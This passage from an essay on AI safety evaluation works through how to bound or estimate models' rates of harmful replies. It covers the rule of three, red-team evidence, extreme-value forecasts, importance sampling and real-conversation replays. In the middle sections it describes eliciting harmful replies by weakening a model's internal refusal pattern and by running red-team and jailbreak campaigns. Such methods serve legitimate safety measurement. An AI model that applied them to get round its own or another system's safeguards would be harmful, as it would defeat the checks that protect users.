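A test in which the model never fails does not show that it never will, but it does put a ceiling on the failure rate. Suppose each test item is an independent draw from some population of prompts, and the model fails with probability p on each draw. The chance that it passes all n items is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

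(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Doctors use it for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial, and reliability engineers face the same problem with parts that have not yet failed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of the point that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

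AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 3/520, or about 0.58%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. But if people sent a million similar requests a day, a 0.58% failure rate would still mean more than 5,700 harmful replies daily.

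The bound shrinks slowly as the test grows. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which applies the same equation to software that reads financial documents, calculates that a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 trials without a failure. A bound of 1 in 1 million would take about 3 million such trials.

These figures assume the items are independent, but benchmark prompts often are not, because their designers write many variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others, so ten variations provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so AdvBench's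 520 prompts would count as about 274 independent prompts and the bound would rise to roughly 1 in 91. Kaur recommends this only as an approximation and prefers a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

A bound also covers only the failures that the grader recognises. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound on the true rate is twice as high.

The rule of three applies to a kind of failure that the tester has already defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with kinds that have not yet appeared. Its calculations use the number of failure types seen exactly once so far, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 1,000 test sessions have turned up eight types of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next session contains a completely new type is about 8 in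 1,000. A long list of one-off failures therefore suggests that there are more types to find.

### How many clean results a claim requires

Kaur also works in the other direction, starting from a claim that a developer might want to make and calculating how many clean results would support it. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. It uses these symbols:

- p is the failure rate if the model is the riskier of the two.
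- r is the safer model's failure rate as a fraction of p. Kaur uses 0.5, so the safer model fails half as often.
- n is the number of independent test prompts, all of which the model passes.
- Λ is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result from the riskier model divided by the chance of one from the safer model.
- τ is the threshold that Λ has to reach. If τ is 0.1, the test has to cut the odds that the model is the riskier one to a tenth of what they were.

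A model passes n prompts with probability (1 − p)^n if it is the riskier one and (1 − rp)^n if it is the safer one. Hence:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Setting Λ equal to τ and solving for n gives the required number of prompts:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]

Kaur's results for four failure rates are as follows.

| Claim after a clean result | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
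|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has an upper 95% bound | any n | any n | any n | any n |
| The odds of the riskier model fall to a half (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with failure rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall to a tenth (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
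| Feasible with 100,000 prompts? | yes | yes | yes | no |

The row for τ = 0.1 is easy to check. When p is 0.01, the safer model fails at a rate of 0.005. Dividing the logarithm of 0.1 (−2.3026) by the logarithm of 0.99/0.995 (−0.0050378) gives 457.06, which rounds up to 458 prompts. The same calculation for the other three rates gives 4,601.7, 46,048.2 and 460,513.5, which also round up to Kaur's figures. The third row uses only (1 − p)^n, as the rule of three does, so r does not affect it.

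The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Passing all of them would support every claim in the first column, but only the upper bound and the halving of the odds in the second. AdvBench's 520 prompts would be too few to support the halving in the second column. For failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, Kaur concludes that no passive benchmark of feasible size would be enough and that developers should turn to other kinds of evidence.

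The threshold τ should depend on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs τ = 0.01. Meeting that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure if the failure rate in question is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Much of the difficulty comes from the choice of r, because a model that fails 1% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that fails 0.5% of the time. If the safer model never failed, 230 clean prompts would be enough to cut the odds to a tenth at p = 0.01, about half of Kaur's 458. Searching for very rare failures would still be impractical, since even half of 460,514 prompts is too many.

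For those rare failures, a single bad output can be stronger evidence than a clean result, meaning a test with no failures. With 520 prompts and p = 1 in 1,000, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by 0.77, while exactly one failure multiplies them by 1.54. At 1 in 100,000, a clean result changes the odds by only about 0.3%, while one failure nearly doubles them. When p is above about 1.3 in 1,000, a clean result is the stronger evidence.

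A skilled attacker can make huge tests unnecessary. Kaur imagines a team whose attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value (0.1 divided by 0.9). A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team could break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure would reduce the odds only to two-thirds of their previous value.

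Testers therefore need to know how often their attacks succeed against both safe and unsafe models, which a success rate alone does not show. They can estimate the rate for unsafe models by attacking a model they know is unsafe. Estimating the rate for safe models is harder because it requires a model they know is safe. They also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who tries 100 prompts, each in response to the last reply, has not run 100 independent tests.

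### Extrapolating from the worst queries

The counts so far treat each reply as a pass or fail. Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by measuring the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A model's replies vary, so a query that gets 999 refusals may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. The worst query in a larger set will probably have a higher elicitation probability, and they try to forecast how much higher.

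First they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test (a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores). Among n queries, the worst should lie roughly in the top 1/n. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives its score, and undoing the conversion gives its elicitation probability:

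ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

In practice, the exponent of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in 10,000 tries (10^−4) and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 1,000 (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by another quarter, to 2.25, the worst of 10,000 queries fails about once in 180 tries. If it shrinks by a quarter again, to 1.69, the worst of 100,000 fails about once in 50.

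To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that several Claude models would respond with a particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

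The forecasts' average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

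The probability of one exact sentence is a crude estimate of the probability of a harmful answer, which could take many forms. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time.

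None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a popular chatbot. The largest step was three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a week of ChatGPT messages takes more than seven. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue that far, but they could not test this.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to a single query. They use importance sampling, drawing replies from a modified copy of the model that fails often. They make this copy by weakening the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing a request. To correct for the modification, they calculate how likely each reply was under the original model and under the copy.

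With k replies x₁ to x_k from the copy, the estimate is:

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model would write reply xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the probability that the copy would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. Each harmful reply counts for less if the copy is much more likely than the original to write it.

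In an invented example, a query has only three possible replies, two of them harmful. The original model gives one of the harmful replies once in 10,000 tries, and the copy does so half the time.

| Reply | Probability in the original | Probability in the copy | Weight (original ÷ copy) | Times seen in 10 samples | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed | 5 | 0 |
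| Harmful reply A | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 3 | 0.0009 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 2 | 0.0001 |

The contributions add up to 0.001, and dividing by ten samples gives 0.0001, the right answer. Ten replies from the original model would almost certainly all have been refusals. The estimate still varies by chance, and would have been 0.000125 if the ten samples had included four of reply A and one of reply B.

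The method is much less reliable if the original model can fail in a way that the copy rarely does. Suppose both models gave a harmful reply C once in 10,000 tries. Ten samples would nearly always miss it, so the estimate would nearly always be too low.

In their main experiment, Angell and colleagues applied the method to the 313 harmful requests and five small models. Most estimates from 1,000 replies per request closely matched the results of 10,000 replies from the original model. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

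That comparison can't confirm the lowest estimates. Ten failures in 10,000 replies are compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and zero failures show only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. The estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4 therefore hasn't been checked directly. The higher estimates for reworded questions are better supported, because Angell and colleagues sampled from the original models and found that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

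Outside evaluators can't use this method on most commercial models, since it requires access to their internal workings. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for an unsafe copy by sampling from the original model and, at intervals, shifting their effort towards the half-written replies that seem most likely to end in a failure.

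Wu and Hilton had earlier applied reweighting to inputs, searching artificial distributions of prompts for those that led very small models to produce a chosen word or word fragment. The true probabilities of these outputs, which they found by running each model about 4 billion times, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. With 65,536 runs per estimate, reweighting did better than their other methods. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs such searches often find no triggering input, so the estimate is zero. They argue that the best method depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. An auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while someone with a limited budget for investigating false alarms might not.

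### Whether the estimates survive a change of inputs

All these methods need an assumption about what people will type. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a given query, but not how often people will send it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimated the chance that 12 models would consume excessive computing resources, found that the estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts.

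The same objection applies to a test that finds no failures. If all of a model's failures involve one dialect, which makes up 0.1% of the test and 90% of real use, the model could easily pass 520 prompts and still fail most of its users. As Kaur says, a clean result places no upper limit on the failure rate in production without some assumption that connects the test to real use.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary chat, so the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers type. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, provides more realistic inputs, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box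 Language Models* points out that this method loses resolution when failures are sufficiently rare.

Defenders of adversarial testing can reply that some bounds on the failure rate hold for any mix of the situations tested. The failure rate in production is a weighted average of the rates in each situation, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If the rate is below 1% in every situation, the overall rate is below 1% however often each one comes up.

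Such a bound takes more testing, because it has to hold for all the situations at once. With 12 categories, as in CAREBench, a cautious tester would divide the 5% chance of error among them, which changes the rule of three from 3/n to about 5.5/n. A model that passed 500 independent prompts in each category would have a failure rate below about 1.1% in any mix of the 12. CAREBench averages about 42 prompts per category, which would give a bound of 12%. The prompts within each category would still have to be typical of it, and the bound would not cover situations outside the 12 categories.

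Repairs are also useful when nobody knows the distribution of inputs. If a model helps a stranger find out where a child's photograph was taken, its developer can fix that without estimating how many strangers will ask. But the fix may work only for the prompts that revealed the problem. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against one search method generally gives weak protection against others, so a developer should search again by a different method after each repair. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have withheld some of their prompts to test whether future models have merely learned the published ones.

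Frequency matters again when a developer has found more failures than it can fix before release. The developer can rank them by severity, but a moderate failure that affects thousands of people may deserve attention before a severe one that nobody will trigger.

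## The view that benchmark rates can be corrected with data on exposure

A developer that wants to rank failures by the number of people they affect needs to know how often each kind of request comes up. Yu and colleagues would use such data to correct benchmark scores. Besides the reliance on pass-fail rates and the neglect of severity, their review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 68% test single exchanges, which miss any harm that builds up over a long conversation, and that 89% use a fixed set of items. Only 38% base their definitions of harm on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. (Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.)

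Proponents of this view would still keep the benchmarks. They think expected harm can be estimated by multiplying the failure rate by other factors, which rough data can supply. They aim to get the order of magnitude right.

### Weighting failure rates by prevalence

For each category of harmful content, Yu and colleagues calculate:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark with risk categories drawn from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Prevalence is each category's share of WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The product estimates how many bad replies a model would give per query.

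Yu and colleagues apply the formula to 20 models from 2023 and 2024. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, it works out as follows:

| Category | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Prevalence | Bad replies per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
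| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model fails at similar rates on violence and sexual content, but it would give almost ten times as many bad replies about sex because people ask about it more. These figures come from the paper's appendix. A summary table in the main text swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results, so those rows do not match the formula. The formula would give 150 bad replies for violence and 900 for sexual content with the refusal rates in that table.

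Another reason the estimates are probably somewhat too high is that subtracting AIR 2024's refusal rate from 1 treats every ambiguous answer as a failure. AIR 2024 gives a reply one point for a refusal, half a point for an ambiguous answer and none for harmful compliance, but its refusal rate counts only replies with a full point.

Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where the same prevalence multiplies every model's failure rate, but the ranking can change when the categories are added together. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of requests and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refuses 82.9%. After weighting, however, Opus would give more bad replies than Llama, about 2,000 per 100,000 queries compared with about 1,370. The order reverses because Llama refuses more of the requests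 for sexual content, which make up 86% of the queries in the four categories. Such a total also counts a sexual reply and a reply that encourages self-harm as equally bad.

OpenAI's production data allow a crude check of the method. If 0.14% of ChatGPT messages fell into the hate and toxicity category, as in WildChat, GPT-5.4's 21% failure rate on harassment items would become 29 bad replies per 100,000. Williams and colleagues found 63.4, so the corrected estimate is about half the observed rate, whereas the raw score was about 330 times too high. Some of the improvement must be luck, because harassment is not the same category as hate and toxicity, the two groups of users differ, and the test items are unusually difficult.

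### An estimate of copyright liability

Yu and colleagues also estimate how much a chatbot platform might pay in a year because people trick its model into reproducing copyrighted text. They take the failure rate from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether attacks can make models comply with harmful requests.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 1,000 daily users with about 10 queries each |
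| Share that are jailbreaks asking for copyrighted text | 1% | Share of WildChat queries that match well-known jailbreak patterns |
| Failure rate on such queries | 0.6% | GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench's copyright items |
| Chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | US copyright lawsuits divided by takedown notices |
| Cost per case | $31,591 | Typical award in 202 US cases |

The first three factors give 219 infringing replies a year. With a 0.2% chance of enforcement, that makes 0.44 cases a year, or one every two or three years. At $31,591 per case, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round the factors to whole or half powers of ten and arrive at $10,000.

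A platform's operator knows how many queries it gets. The failure rate applies to one model and a fixed set of jailbreak templates, but a developer can run the same test on its own model. The other three factors are much less certain.

To estimate the chance of enforcement, Yu and colleagues divide 3,944 federal lawsuits a year by about 2 million takedown notices, which gives about 0.2%. A takedown notice usually concerns something a rights holder has found online, but a chatbot's reply may be seen by only one user, so the true chance per infringing reply could be far below that.

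The 1% in the second row is the share of queries that match a jailbreak pattern, whatever they ask for. Yu and colleagues had no reliable figure for how many of these queries concern copyright, so they used the whole 1%. If only 2% of these queries ask for copyrighted text, the estimate falls from $14,000 to about $280. The researchers acknowledge this problem and also point out an error in the other direction, because the 1% leaves out people who ask for a paywalled article without a jailbreak.

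The awards vary the most. The range within two standard deviations of the typical award, on a logarithmic scale, is $345 to $2.9 million. Using those two figures in the calculation gives $150 and $1.3 million a year.

The typical award of $31,591 is also the wrong figure for calculating an expected cost, which needs the ordinary average. It is an average taken on the logarithmic scale, which dampens the effect of very large awards. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary average is about 13 times as high, or roughly $400,000, and the expected cost rises to about $180,000 a year. The size of the award therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty that can be calculated from these data. The copyright share might matter just as much, but no one has measured it.

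### Teenagers and mental-health advice

The paper's most recent example is a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. The prompts include direct disclosures, hints, role-play and multi-turn conversations. A language model graded the replies on a scale developed for judging therapists, and its labels exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30.

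To get from these grades to a population, Yu and colleagues estimate how many relevant conversations each model has in a month:

monthly interactions = N × f × π × q

The estimate uses 5.4 million for N, the number of American teenagers who have used generative AI for mental-health advice, and an assumed value for f, the number of interactions per teenager each month. π is the model's platform share, and q is how common the problem is among teenagers, according to a national survey of risky behaviour. Multiplying the interactions by the severity of the scenarios and by how far the replies fall short gives a "burden" of potential harm.

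By this method, about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month involve self-injury without suicidal intent and get a reply that falls below "good" on empathy and understanding. That is 4.2% of such conversations. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, the results are:

| Model | Platform share | Replies below "good" | Monthly interactions | Burden | Relative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 14 |
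| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10% | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have the same rate of substandard replies, but the estimated burden of GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times as large. Platform share alone would make it about 20 times as large. The gap is smaller because GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower burden per interaction, about 0.34 compared with about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The rate of substandard replies doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't measure how bad each reply was.

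The row for Gemini does not fit the formula. N, f and q are the same for all three models, so interactions should be proportional to platform share. The other two rows have about 780 interactions per percentage point, so Gemini should have 7,800 rather than 14,000. Its share would have to be about 18% to produce 14,000. If the printed share of 10% is correct, Gemini's burden is about 4,300, which is nearly four times that of Claude Sonnet 5 rather than seven times.

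Platform share is itself a proxy for exposure. It is based on estimates of how many teenagers each platform reaches, and teenagers may not discuss their troubles with the chatbot they use for homework.

Whether to include platform share depends on who will use the result. A regulator deciding which company to investigate first would want to include it. A parent choosing a chatbot for one child should leave it out, and would then rate GPT-5.6 Sol above Claude Sonnet 5 on this scenario.

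Yu and colleagues call the figures illustrations of possible exposure, and say that the burden does not estimate the probability of harm, the number of people harmed or any observed clinical outcome.

### Risk models that rely on expert judgement

Chat logs are little help with deliberate crimes such as ransomware attacks. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and many victims do not disclose attacks. Yet developers' safety frameworks often call for safeguards once a model scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that such a threshold does not show how large the risk is or whether the safeguards are enough.

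Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have tried to fill the gap by asking experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), they ran a pilot on one step of an imagined attack. A criminal group has used email to get into the systems of a large American company and must now create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

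The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team took seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, then split into two groups to discuss their answers for five minutes before revising them.

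For the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, the estimates were 30–35%. For a model that could solve the hardest of the five tasks, they were 40–65%, but the experts' final answers differed sharply between the two groups. Three experts in one group answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other both answered 38%. The average of these five answers is 58%, which is not close to any of them.

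The two groups disagreed about ecological validity. The first group thought many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought the puzzles were isolated problems, whereas real malware development is messy. After the discussion, one expert in the second group noted that he or she should think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

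Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues dropped two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The discussion may also have widened the gap between the groups, because each group talked only among themselves. On the fourth task, one member of the first group raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after hearing colleagues' estimates of 55% and 60%. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not help, and called for tests closer to the real activity.

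A larger study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same basic form:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker had completed the one before. For every factor, they estimated a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. Experts then estimated how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.

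Measuring the harm that AI adds requires a baseline without AI. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most developers' frameworks instead compare a new model with existing AI models. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a developer could accept every one while the total risk keeps growing.

For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Each expert gave 50 best guesses, along with the highest and lowest plausible values and a level of confidence. The researchers then drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time, multiplied them through the model and repeated this to get a spread of possible damage.

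For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. They compared its answers with the human estimates for the ransomware model. Its probabilities were within 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Estimates of the increase in total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Errors in a product multiply, so if three factors are each 70% too low, the result is too low by a factor of 37.

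Nobody knows whether the humans or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. One human apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on how to evaluate simulated panels before anyone uses them in a risk model.

With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models and fell in the other two. The simulated experts estimated that AI tools might hinder attackers who were already skilled, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average. That part of the decrease comes from the method rather than from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

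A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a blog post about the nine models, argued that if experts can see everything an AI model can do, it would be more accurate to ask them directly how much damage they expect than to rely on benchmarks. The commenter also doubted that the benchmark scores of Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, were very informative about its potential impact.

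GovAI, a research organization, did something close to this in a 2025 pilot survey, described in its *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. It asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

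This kind of question skips the step on which the experts in the malware pilot disagreed. It also works for models that do not exist yet, which is one of the main advantages Murray and colleagues claim for benchmarks. But someone still has to find out whether a particular model gives attackers that ability, and a puzzle benchmark may be a poor way to do so. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's method in full, describes a direct mapping from ability to risk as desirable but uses expert judgement as an intermediate step.

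The approach also works better for some risks than for others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses public incident data to calibrate a cyber model, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a quantitative threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as clear estimates, and that there is no historical record of people losing control of an AI system.

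### Where reweighting goes wrong

Reweighting a benchmark works only if the test items in each category resemble the real requests in that category. The same condition applies to an opinion poll that reached too many pensioners. The pollster can give each pensioner less weight, but this corrects the poll only if the pensioners who answered think like those who did not.

The items in a benchmark category often don't represent the real requests in that category. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" included both practical planning and fictional role-play. Suppose that a model fails 5% of planning requests and 40% of role-play requests. If 80% of the benchmark items are about planning and the rest are role-play, its failure rate on the benchmark is 12%. If 95% of real requests in the category are role-play and the rest are about planning, its failure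 rate in use is 38%. Multiplying the 12% by the prevalence of the whole category would give less than a third of the true figure, even if the prevalence were accurate.

Splitting the category in two would solve this problem. But each smaller category would need its own prevalence estimate and enough test items to measure a failure rate, and nobody can be sure they have found the division that matters. The study that Yu and colleagues cite also found harmless-looking prompts that drew harmful replies. Data on how often people make harmful requests would miss those cases.

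Reweighting also cannot make up for categories that the benchmark lacks. AIR 2024 compared its list of detailed risk categories with three earlier benchmarks, the most comprehensive of which covered only 71% of the list. AIR 2024 itself consists of single exchanges, so it cannot detect manipulation that builds up over many turns.

Yu and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin for such gaps and treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk. A margin makes sense for missing categories, but a raw failure rate from an adversarial test is not a lower bound on the production rate, as GPT-5.4's harassment score shows. Even a weighted estimate can be too high if the test items are harder than real requests.

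Prevalence can also change in response to the model. If a chatbot becomes known for writing sexual stories, people who want them will use it more, and if it refuses, they may go elsewhere. If a new version fails twice as often in some category, and this doubles the number of requests in that category, the number of bad replies quadruples. A calculation with the old prevalence would predict only a doubling.

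Criminals also change their methods. Murray and colleagues mention Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A model of the older kind of attack would be wrong about both the steps the group takes and the damage it does. The nine models also leave out any new defences, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders catch up, the estimates will be too high.

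### Criticising an estimate term by term

Roel Dobbe, a researcher on system safety, argues that this kind of calculation may not suit AI, because failures arise from complex interactions between technology and society rather than from parts that break at random. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation. Engineers in those fields know their risk models are incomplete. They use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis.

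Their better argument is that an explicit estimate exposes its assumptions. Anyone who judges a release decision already has some view of how common and how serious a failure will be, even if it is unstated. Once the factors are written down, a reader can notice that the copyright calculation uses the wrong kind of average or that Gemini's interactions do not match its platform share. Murray and colleagues make the same case for publishing their numbers, which let experts pinpoint where they disagree. In the malware pilot, a gap of more than 30 percentage points turned out to come from a disagreement about whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks.

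Readers may remember "14 times the burden" and forget the assumptions behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Reporting a range would help, but only if it covers the factors nobody has measured as well as those with a known spread.

Criticizing a factor is most useful when someone then measures it. For the copyright estimate, a researcher could randomly sample 400 of the 9,845 WildChat queries that match a jailbreak pattern and count how many ask for copyrighted text. If none did, the rule of three would put the share below 0.75%, and with the other factors unchanged, the expected cost would fall from about $14,000 a year to at most about $100.

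## The view that models should be tested on real conversations

If a developer tests an unreleased model on a random sample of real conversations, in keeping with Brunswik's representative design, the share of bad replies in the sample is an estimate of the share in production. The developer therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of exposure, such as the one Yu and colleagues took from WildChat.

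OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation". Three of its researchers published a precursor in December 2025 in a blog post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Williams and colleagues published the full method in June 2026, comparing forecasts for several models with what those models did in ChatGPT.

### How a replay works

The method has six steps:

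1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and drop everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a set-up that imitates the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
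4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, write grading instructions for each kind, and then freeze those instructions.
5. The graders label the new replies. The share that they flag in a category is the forecast for that category.
6. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the two rates.

For example, a user asks GPT-5.2 for a cover letter, complains that the first draft is stiff, and gets a second draft. If the complaint is the message picked, GPT-5.4 receives the request, GPT-5.2's first draft and the complaint, and writes its own second draft. Williams and colleagues write this as 5.4 → 5.2, with the model that writes the reply on the left and the source of the prefixes on the right.

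In a replay, the new model writes only the last reply. The older model wrote all the earlier ones, so a replay can't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had taken part from the start. De Vries and colleagues made a similar complaint about tests that fix the earlier turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found that this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

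A replay, unlike a benchmark score, gives a prediction that the model's behavior after release can prove wrong. In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues write that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards".

### The forecasts and their timing

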